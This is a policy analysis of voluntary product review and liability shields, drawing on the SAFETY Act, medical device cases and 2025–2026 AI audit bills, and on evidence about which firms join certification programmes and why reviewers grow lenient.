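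The role of cost is harder to assess. The FDA expects its ingredient proposal to cost each affected small business between $7,800 and $53,100, a range that includes the $21,411 it estimated for a crop notice in 2001. But $21,411 was trivial for a multinational seed company, whereas the FDA calculates that its proposal would cost small ingredient makers more than 3 percent of their annual revenue.

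The comparison cannot show how much each difference contributes to participation. Crop developers were few, large and visible, sold into bulk export markets, and faced a suspicious public. The FDA received more than 35,000 written comments on modified foods after three public meetings in 1999. Any one of these factors might have been enough to make developers take part, or they might have worked only in combination.

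Genome editing may help separate these explanations, because it could bring in smaller developers while leaving the FDA's powers unchanged. The FDA's guidance for genome-edited plants keeps engagement voluntary and lets developers of some foods meet with the agency instead of completing a full consultation. If many of the new developers skip both, that would suggest the original group took part in large part because it was small.

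## Does protection from lawsuits attract firms, and does it weaken the review?

A legislature can make a voluntary review more attractive to firms by adding a liability shield, which increases L, the firm's saving on damages and insurance. The shield costs the government little because injured people, who can no longer recover their losses, bear most of the cost.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether an injured person can sue the reviewer for passing a dangerous product. They could protect only the maker from lawsuits, or only the reviewer, as a federal AI bill of 2026 would.

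### A shield for anti-terrorism products

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that sold security products feared that lawsuits could ruin them if a bomb detector or a team of guards failed to stop another attack. In 2002 Congress passed the SAFETY Act, which lets a seller ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to review its product but doesn't require a review before the product goes on sale. *Safety Act Legislation* (U.S. Congress, 2002) lists criteria for the review, including whether the product is useful and whether the seller's possible liability is extraordinarily large. DHS also considers whether the seller would probably not sell the product without protection from lawsuits, according to the *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (Government Technology & Services Coalition, 2012).

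The Act offers two levels of protection. At the first, Designation, DHS decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and that amount is also the most the seller can owe after a terrorist attack. If DHS requires $50 million of insurance and an attack causes $400 million of losses, the victims can recover no more than $50 million from the seller. They must sue in federal court and cannot get punitive damages, and the court deducts from their award what they receive from other sources, such as their own insurance.

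Certification, the second level, requires a closer review of whether the product works as intended and is safe to use. It lets the seller raise the government contractor defence, which courts developed for companies that build military equipment to government specifications. A victim can defeat the defence only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to DHS. The U.S. Code gives no protection from lawsuits to people who commit or assist an attack.

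Few firms applied at first. DHS had expected 1,000 applications, but by May 2004 it had received 83 preliminary applications and 19 full ones, and had approved none, according to Crowell & Moring's *Safety Act Red Tape Wins The First Round* (2004). The chairmen of three congressional committees complained about red tape. An article from the Federal Bar Association (2008) reported that the government was still struggling to get companies to take part. Applicants had to describe their technology, their insurance and their need for protection in a long application kit.

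The programme is still running, and DHS's *Approved Technologies* includes a security guard service that the department approved in February 2026 for five years. But the slow start shows that even very strong protection may not attract firms if applying is burdensome. The protection is also worth less than it first appears, because it matters only if terrorists attack, and most sellers will never need it.

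The best-known attempt to use the Act followed the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017, when a gunman firing from the Mandalay Bay hotel killed 60 people at a music festival. In 2018 the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing. MGM relied on the certification of Contemporary Services Corporation, which had provided security at the festival, and argued that the Act also protected the customers of a certified service. The victims' lawyers replied that DHS had never declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and that their claims concerned security at the hotel. In 2019, before any court had ruled on the question, MGM agreed to pay up to $800 million, most of it from insurers. Legal protection granted to one firm may therefore tempt other firms to claim it for conduct that the reviewer never examined.

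### Twenty hours or 1,200

Two Supreme Court cases on medical devices suggest how a legislature might decide how much protection from lawsuits a product should get for passing a review. The reviews in these cases were compulsory, but the Court had to decide how each one affected an injured patient's right to sue. A 1976 law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them, and manufacturers argued that a successful lawsuit under state law amounted to such a requirement.

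In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the device through its shorter process, which checks whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers can now hire private reviewers for this process. The Court noted that such a review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval. It held that the shorter review did not block her claims, because the FDA had compared the pacemaker with an older device and had not required any particular design.

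*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery during a heart procedure. The device had gone through the FDA's full approval process, which weighed its risks and benefits, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the patient could not use state law to demand a safer design or a different warning. He could still have sued if Medtronic had broken the FDA's requirements.

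The full review took 60 times as long and gave firms far more protection. But the Court was interpreting a statute, not designing an incentive, and a thorough review does not automatically protect a firm from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over the warnings on a drug that the FDA had fully approved, partly because Congress had never passed a similar provision for prescription drugs. Legislators could still deliberately tie legal protection to the depth of review. They could treat a brief test as one piece of evidence in court, give a deeper review more weight, and grant immunity only for reviews as demanding as the FDA's full approval.

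Protection can also depend on what the reviewer examined. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot tested only for the safety of its cord. Passing that test should not help the maker if the heating element starts a fire. Protection should lapse if the maker changes the product in a way that makes the old results unreliable.

### How a full programme can make products less safe

Protection from lawsuits can bring every maker into a review and still increase the harm their products cause. Suppose ten identical makers sell heaters. If a maker spends $1 million on safety, its heaters will cause $10 million of harm on average, and if it spends $3 million, they will cause $5 million. Courts make it pay for all of this harm, so it spends the $3 million because its total cost is then $8 million instead of $11 million.

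A voluntary review would cost each maker $4 million in fees and delay. For simplicity, the cost is the same for a brief review, which removes 20 percent of the harm, and a thorough one, which removes 60 percent. Even the thorough review would save a careful maker only $3 million in damages, so no maker would apply.

The state then excuses makers that pass the review from paying 70 percent of their damages. All ten makers now apply. But each also cuts its safety spending to $1 million, because the other $2 million would mostly save money for other people. After a thorough review, that $2 million would prevent $2 million of harm, but the maker would otherwise have paid for only $0.6 million of it.

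| $ million per maker | No shield, no review | Shield, brief review | Shield, thorough review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's spending on safety | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of review | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Harm from heaters | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Damages the maker pays | 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Maker's total cost | 8 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Harm that victims pay for themselves | 0 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

Participation rises from zero to 100 percent whether the review is brief or thorough. With the brief review, harm per maker rises from $5 million to $8 million. With the thorough review, it falls to $4 million, though victims now pay for most of it. The review must remove at least half of the harm to make up for the care that makers stop taking.

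The example assumes that courts already make firms pay for all the harm they cause. Under that assumption, a shield cannot be worth its total cost. Even with the thorough review, safety spending, review and harm total $9 million per maker, compared with $8 million before the shield. The case for a shield is much stronger when victims can rarely prove what injured them or the maker could never pay, because lawsuits then do less to encourage care. It is also stronger when fear of lawsuits keeps a valuable product off the market, which is why the SAFETY Act's criteria cover that situation.

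### Suing the reviewer

When Underwriters Laboratories (UL) moved from insurers' backing to manufacturers' fees, it lost financial pressure to review products carefully. Lawsuits against a careless reviewer can restore some of that pressure.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued UL, which had approved the design. A federal court in Delaware let his negligence claim go ahead, although he had no contract with UL. *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969) allowed a similar claim against the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*. A Californian woman had slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal, and claimed that the publisher had tested them carelessly or not at all. An appeal court held that she could sue for negligent misrepresentation because the publisher had used its seal to persuade people to buy.

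The court also held that Hearst was not automatically liable for every defect, because it had not made or sold the shoes. It could be liable for carelessly endorsing a slippery design, but not for failing to notice one faulty pair among thousands of good ones. This is a sensible limit for any reviewer that tests samples.

European courts faced a much larger case after the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. European law required a certifier's approval, and PIP chose and paid TÜV. A German patient sued TÜV, and in 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the maker's business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court left it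 to national law to set the conditions under which patients could claim damages from a certifier.

National courts then reached different results over the same implants, so TÜV's exposure to liability depended heavily on where a patient sued. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim. In France, the highest civil court overturned a decision in TÜV's favour in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021. Appeals continued after that.

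The threat of damages can make a reviewer more careful, but it can also put the reviewer out of business. Suppose a laboratory charges $200,000 for a review and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a product that then does $500 million of harm. If it had to pay for all of that harm, it would expect to lose $500,000 per review. If an extra $100,000 test halved the risk, it would cut the expected damages by $250,000, so the laboratory would run it. But the remaining $250,000 in expected damages would still exceed the fee, and the laboratory would have to raise its price sharply or stop reviewing.

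A laboratory with only $5 million in assets, by contrast, would skip the extra test. It cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $5,000, and the test would reduce that loss by only $2,500. If disaster struck, it would go bankrupt. Unlimited liability can therefore drive out well-funded reviewers and leave poorly funded ones. Compulsory insurance with a limit on damages would reduce this problem and give the reviewer's insurer a reason to check its work, much as Hartford inspected the boilers it insured.

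### California's shield disappears

The first version of California's SB 813, in March 2025, offered AI companies strong protection from lawsuits. The state's attorney general would approve private reviewers, and a company could choose to have one of them certify an AI model or application. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

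Fathom, a non-profit that hoped to become one of the reviewers, sponsored the bill. Supporters argued that government agencies could not keep up with a technology whose abilities are hard to predict, and that independent experts could revise their standards faster while the state set the goals and held the reviewers to account. They considered the legal protection a fair exchange for meeting a higher standard than the law demanded, and thought few companies would volunteer without some reward.

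The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes a hypothetical company that puts certified driving software into its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one kills a pedestrian, the family can recover nothing from the company or the software's developer. The protection from lawsuits would also give companies a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about a danger could turn an accident into intentional misconduct. Reviewers competing for clients might lower their standards, as in Lerner and Tirole's model, and the worst penalty they faced under the bill was losing their state approval.

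The state's trial lawyers, also quoted in the analysis, objected that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good safety standard, and the court can decide whether that was reasonable. They argued that immunity makes a difference mainly when the standard was poor or the company was careless in some other way. A coalition of technology and children's groups added that if lawmakers wanted AI companies to be reviewed, they could simply require it.

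Business groups opposed the bill too. Protection from lawsuits was evidently not enough to win them over when they disliked the review attached to it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague terms such as "heightened care", and the trade group TechNet objected to the limits on industry's role in the new bodies.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with contrary evidence. The bill stalled that year, and Fathom's co-founder told Axios, in *Bill spotlight* (2025), that a refined version would return with a different type of legal protection. A later draft dropped the presumption, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

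Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not shield companies from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Audits are voluntary. A state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving reviewers. Reviewers may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as it does not depend on the result.

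### Immunity without a review

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June, would protect developers from lawsuits when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional relies on an AI product that makes an error. It would not protect reckless developers. The bill would require the developer to publish a description of the model's training data, testing, limits and safeguards, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour, and to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product can fail.

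Lummis argued that the bill does not grant "blanket immunity" and that professionals would still have a duty to check the system's output (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation*, 2025). That argument is reasonable for errors a careful doctor would catch, but weaker for those that even a careful doctor would miss. The bill also involves no outside reviewer, so a developer could earn immunity by accurately describing a poorly tested product, although the publicity might discourage it from selling one.

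The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025). In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among enacted laws.

### State bills with narrower protection

Several 2026 state bills concern "independent verification organisations", private reviewers that a state approves to assess AI products. Ohio's H.B. 628 has one of the more carefully designed liability protections. A company whose product had passed review would be presumed not liable, but only for harm from a risk that the reviewer was licensed to check and had checked (Maisva 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*).

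An injured person could defeat the presumption by showing that the company had been reckless, misled the reviewer, hidden a newly discovered risk or ignored an order to fix a problem. These conditions address much of the weakness in the heater example, because a firm that stops looking after its product can lose its protection. But the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require, and would have to prove that the misconduct caused the injury. Most of that evidence would be in the company's and reviewer's files. An ordinary careless mistake outside the listed grounds would not defeat the presumption.

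Connecticut has enacted a weaker form of protection. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state will approve up to five reviewers for a pilot that starts in July 2027 and ends in June 2030. In a private lawsuit over injury or property damage, a company can use its verification as evidence if the reviewer was approved to assess that kind of harm. It cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misinformed the reviewer or failed to make a required correction. The legislature later passed HB 5222, which replaces this section with substantially similar provisions, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis.

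Virginia has so far only ordered a study, through the General Assembly's *SB 384* (2026). A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would create a licence for reviewers.

### Protecting the reviewer instead

The main proposals in Congress would make review compulsory for the largest developers and protect reviewers from lawsuits. A discussion draft of June 2026 would have made reviewers immune from claims over losses from any AI model they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in the House of Representatives in July, would make a licensed reviewer immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. The only exception would be wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, proved by clear and convincing evidence.

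Claims of carelessness, like those against UL and the *Good Housekeeping* publisher, would therefore fail if the harm was catastrophic. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. No ordinary testing laboratory could pay for harm on that scale, so qualified reviewers might refuse the work without some protection. But full immunity for carelessness goes further than that problem requires, because a limit on damages, backed by insurance, would protect reviewers while still giving them a financial reason to be careful.

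The bill would also check reviewers by requiring them to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and by letting officials order another assessment to test the first one's findings. A second assessment could be a good substitute for lawsuits because it can expose a careless review before anyone is hurt, but only if officials order one. Developers would probably remain open to ordinary negligence claims, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says that generally applicable state laws would stay in force. The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

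| Measure | Protection from lawsuits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, first version (California) | Certified products immune except for intentional misconduct | Replaced by amendment |
| SB 813, final version (California) | Audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case | Law since September 2026 |
| RISE Act (federal) | Developers immune for errors in professional use if they publish required information | In Senate committee, June 2026 |
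| H.B. 628 (Ohio) | Presumption against liability for verified risks | Introduced December 2025 |
| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | Verification is admissible in private injury lawsuits | Law; pilot starts July 2027 |
| SB 384 (Virginia) | None; orders a study | Law |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Reviewers immune except for wilful misconduct | In House committee, September 2026 |

### How much is evidence worth?

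The two states that have enacted rules on AI audits in court both let companies use an audit as evidence, but neither shields them from liability. Fathom calls Connecticut's version a "meaningful market incentive" to volunteer. But if the Californian trial lawyers are right that companies could already show a court that they had met a good standard, the new rules add little legal benefit. They remove some doubt about whether a judge would admit the evidence, and a state-approved reviewer may impress a jury more than an unknown consultant would. A company might also worry that the review will produce documents that help the people suing it.

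A small L makes companies less likely to cut back on care after they pass, but it also means they will need other reasons to apply. Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI* describes certification as a "gold standard" seal, and the California committee's analysis suggested that the trust of consumers and government buyers might be reward enough. The first direct evidence should come from Connecticut, where a University of Connecticut institute must report on the pilot by January 31, 2029. Its evaluation may cover how many companies took part and whether the pilot met its targets for preventing harm.

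## Do safer firms join, or weaker ones?

Legal protection may lead more firms to join a review, but if the review is lenient, the extra firms may be the weaker ones. The best evidence on which firms join comes from chemical plants and websites, where researchers could measure members' behaviour without relying on the reviewer's verdict. In the two best-known studies, members had worse records than non-members.

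### Selection and treatment

A gap between members and non-members can arise because weaker firms join (selection) or because joining changes how firms behave (treatment), and a single survey cannot distinguish the two. Suppose each member of a programme emits 120 tonnes of pollution a year and each similar non-member emits 100. If members emitted 150 tonnes before they joined and non-members 110, the programme attracted dirtier firms and may have helped them pollute less. If both groups started at 110, it attracted ordinary firms, which then got worse.

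Earlier records help, but they can also mislead. A plant that had an accidental spill last year will probably look better this year whether or not it joins a programme. A firm that has already ordered cleaner equipment may join because membership will cost it little, and the programme will then get credit for the equipment's effects.

### Who joined Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the program's codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Firms assessed their own progress. The association could revoke a firm's membership but had never done so.

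In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using data on about 1,500 firms and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions figures from the reports plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

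Members' plants tended to be dirtier than their size and branch of industry predicted. About 9 percent of firms belonged in 1990. For a firm with that average chance of belonging, King and Lenox's estimates imply a rise to about 12 percent if its plants are one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) dirtier than their peers, or to about 20 percent if it works in branches that are one standard deviation dirtier. Larger and better-known firms also joined more often. The programme therefore included both industry leaders with a reputation to protect and polluters that could use membership to deflect criticism.

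The firms in the 1990 figures already belonged to the association when it adopted Responsible Care, so they had not really chosen the programme. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 knew about the programme when they joined. They too were dirtier than their peers, though the link was only about half as strong. King and Lenox point out that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

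### Whether members improved

Attracting dirty firms would be good if the programme got them to cut their emissions. After 1990, members' annual rate of improvement rose by less than two percentage points, while non-members' rose by about 11.

Members also improved more slowly when King and Lenox scored plants against their peers, but that result was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with itself over time. This second method controls for lasting differences between firms, but its estimate of the effect of membership depends on the few firms that joined or left during the study. The evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed that improvement.

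The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped non-members more than members by drawing public attention to the firms outside it.

The codes also covered more than emissions. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes research at 16 mid-sized member companies. All of them had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a few had stopped using distributors that fell short.

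Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried more directly to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't, using data on 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. For example, if political pressure in New Jersey pushes Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow finds it cheaper to join, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so any change there should come from membership.

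They found no reduction in pollution relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher, more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6 percent. They compared these results with a simpler analysis that ignored selection and concluded that the firms joining were mostly those that found it harder to cut pollution.

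The method fails if plants share what they learn. If Dow's engineers took a technique from New Jersey to Louisiana, the pressure in New Jersey would affect Louisiana's emissions after all. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this problem, but these checks compare several outside influences with one another, so they can miss a flaw that all the influences share.

### Two privacy seals

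TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show that they met its privacy requirements. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor and sat on that company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It installed programs from the sites on a test computer and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

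Edelman examined about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites that had a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, or 5.4 percent, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. The later journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman 2011), reports the same main finding.

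The Better Business Bureau's privacy seal, BBBOnLine, was harder to get. An applicant had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Evaluators also examined its practices in detail, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected if sites had been chosen at random. This suggests that the stricter seal avoided TRUSTe's problem, but the numbers are too small to rule out luck or prove that the seal attracted unusually good sites.

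TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the finding, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's results, because TRUSTe's rules covered what a site disclosed about personal data but did not restrict how much email it sent or what it bundled with its software. A site could send its users hundreds of messages a week and keep the seal, so Edelman's measure reflects what users cared about better than it reflects compliance with TRUSTe's rules.

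Edelman also found that TRUSTe's membership became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. This is consistent with a programme that builds its reputation on good early members and then attracts others that want to benefit from it. But Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s and judged early members by their later behaviour, so we cannot tell from these figures what a site was like when it joined.

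A federal case makes that gap more important. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe with skipping annual rechecks it had promised, on more than 1,000 occasions between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. If TRUSTe had been equally lax earlier, some of Edelman's 50 bad sites may have legitimately passed their first review and deteriorated afterwards. The seal would still have failed those sites' users, but through treatment rather than selection.

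### Programmes that removed members

In theory, a firm has little reason to join a programme that it expects to expose and expel it. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash that tested this idea on four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not.

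Lenox presents the role of expulsion as speculation, and four programmes are too few to support a firmer claim. Trade programmes also differ in many other ways. Nash notes that members of the textile industry's association could choose whether to join its environmental programme, and that those that did tended to supply companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. Demanding customers could attract cleaner firms to a programme even if it never expels anyone.

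The chemical distributors' association did remove members. Nash reports that in 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to Underwriters Laboratories for checking. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by an outside firm, and it then expelled nine more companies that refused the audits. By April 2000 the auditors had made more than 120 visits and told three companies to fix their systems and pay for a second audit.

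All 12 of these companies lost their membership because they refused an audit rather than because they failed one. An audit requirement may therefore screen out weak firms before an auditor finds anything, since a company with something to hide has more reason to refuse. Unless researchers compare firms when they apply, a programme that expels its worst members will also appear to attract good ones, even if its applicants are ordinary.

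### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. An outside auditor checks the management system, not the plant's emissions. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. In a companion paper the same year, they found that certified facilities also cut their air emissions more than uncertified ones, after allowing for earlier emissions and compliance records.

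This is more encouraging than anything from Responsible Care's early years, but it is mostly evidence about the effect of joining, not about who joins. Customers also influenced who joined. Nash writes that in September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that all their direct suppliers would have to get certified. A supplier that obeys such an order isn't joining because it is unusually clean or unusually dirty, so these orders can weaken both kinds of selection. Researchers still face the risk that certified plants differ from others in ways that past records miss, such as having managers who care more about the environment.

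### Responsible Care with outside auditors

Responsible Care offered its members outside verification from 1994, and about half had gone through it by July 2000. The verifiers checked, for example, whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. Each company owned its report and decided who could see it. Certification by an independent third party became compulsory for all members in 2005.

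In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report that said his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". That shows the research influenced the programme's design, but not that pollution measurably fell.

The 2005 rule changed the programme for all its members at once, which allows a cleaner comparison than earlier researchers had. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used the change to compare emissions at members' plants with those at other plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li and Khanna, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, took the same approach to accidents at 1,460 facilities.

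Both designs estimate the effect of certification on members' plants, but neither directly tests whether certification attracted safer firms. Selection could even distort such a comparison, because members that disliked the new audits could leave the association. If the weakest members left, the average for those remaining would improve even if no plant had changed.

### Which features go with better entrants

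| Programme | Check before or soon after joining | Removal of members | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Self-assessment; outside check optional | None expelled | Dirtier firms |
| TRUSTe | Mainly self-assessment | Two seals revoked in about ten years | Less trustworthy sites |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | Detailed outside evaluation | Not studied | Slightly more trustworthy sites, possibly by chance |

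Programmes that let applicants assess themselves attracted weaker members, the opposite of unravelling, in which the best firms come forward first. An outside check at entry is the feature most clearly associated with better members. The most useful comparison is between two seals run by the Better Business Bureau, a privacy seal and a "reliability" seal that had about 50,000 members and involved less scrutiny of each. Edelman found the reliability seal's members somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's. Because the same organisation ran both seals, a difference in reputation is less likely to explain this result than it would be if two rival reviewers had run them.

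The evidence for expulsion is weaker. It comes from a comparison of four programmes, and the best-documented of these, the distributors' association, introduced expulsion and outside checks together. Expulsion probably needs outside checks to work, because an association that relies on its members' own reports will seldom learn which members to expel.

Careful entry checks also limit how many firms a programme can admit. The Better Business Bureau had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman counted them, and applicants faced a backlog. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

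## Why do some reviewers come to approve almost everything?

The Better Business Bureau kept its privacy seal hard to earn and had to close the programme. A reviewer that depends on applicants' fees can avoid closing by approving more applicants. The main deterrent is the risk of being found out, because firms won't pay for a mark that buyers no longer trust.

### What a lenient reviewer risks

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, models a certifier that can either test a product for a fee and report the truth, or take a bribe to give it top marks without testing it. Buyers learn the real quality once they use the product, and after one false report they never trust the certifier again. The certifier stays honest if the future profit it would lose is worth at least as much to it as the largest bribe it could collect.

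Buyers in Strausz's model always discover a false report. Real buyers often don't, so the condition needs another term for the chance of discovery:

G ≤ d × δπ / (1 − δ)

Here G is the reviewer's gain from one lenient pass, d is the chance that someone discovers it, π is the yearly profit from honest reviewing, and δ is the value today of a dollar due next year.

Suppose a laboratory that tests heaters makes $2 million a year in profit and values a dollar earned next year at 90 cents today. Its future profits are worth $18 million, and it would lose them if it were caught passing a dangerous heater. The maker of such a heater offers it $3 million for a pass. The laboratory should refuse if discovery is certain, but it gains by accepting if the chance of discovery is below one in six.

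The reviewer's gain can take forms other than a cash bribe. Strausz mentions the allegation that the accounting firm Andersen got lucrative extra work in return for approving Enron's false accounts. A reviewer can also gain by skipping the work. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory, mainly to save money, had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease.

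Leniency is safer for the reviewer when failures are rare or slow to appear. If only one dangerous heater model in ten ever causes a fire that someone traces to the laboratory, the expected loss is $1.8 million, less than the $3 million on offer. A 40 percent chance of discovery within the year would cost the laboratory $7.2 million on average, but if the fire comes ten years later, that cost falls to about $2.5 million in today's money.

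Competition between reviewers also makes it harder to keep them honest. With a 50 percent chance of prompt discovery, a laboratory that does all the testing expects to lose $9 million by cheating, which is more than the $3 million the maker offers. If four laboratories share the work equally, each expects to lose only $2.25 million, which is less than the offer. Strausz concludes that a single reviewer can stay honest at a lower fee than several can. Its fee may still have to be higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge.

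A dominant client can get a lenient pass without offering anything extra. Suppose one maker provides 60 percent of the laboratory's profit and will leave if its heater fails the review. Refusing the heater costs the laboratory $10.8 million in future profit, while passing it carries an expected loss of $9 million. If the same maker provided only 5 percent of the profit, refusing would cost $0.9 million, much less than the expected loss from passing the heater.

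After Enron's collapse, Congress separated auditing from consulting so that clients could no longer reward a lenient auditor with other work. Strausz points out that the law also reduced the future income an honest auditor would lose by becoming lenient, so it could have made leniency more common.

### An honest mark that reveals little

A reviewer can also report truthfully but set a very low standard. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimum.

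A reviewer can earn more by approving every product than by reporting each one's true quality. In the earlier market, equal numbers of heaters are worth $100, $50 and $30 to buyers. Suppose that testing is free, a single reviewer controls the only mark, and buyers assume that any heater without it is poor. If the reviewer gives the mark to every heater, buyers pay the average, $60, for a marked heater and $30 for an unmarked one, so the reviewer can charge every maker almost $30, or almost $90 for every three heaters. If it published each heater's true quality instead, the maker of good heaters would pay up to $70 and the maker of middling heaters only up to $20. With one fee for everyone, it could then earn at most $70 for every three heaters.

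Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, whereas in Strausz's model competition makes honesty harder to sustain. Lizzeri's model deals with reviewers that report too little and Strausz's with reviewers that lie, so adding reviewers could lead to fuller reports but also to more lying.

### Fifteen fictitious products

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Energy Department jointly run Energy Star, a voluntary US label for products that use less energy. The label is mostly about electricity bills, not safety, but it has faced a test that few safety reviews have. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, invented four manufacturers, gave them websites and rented mailboxes, and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. The programme approved 15,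 rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

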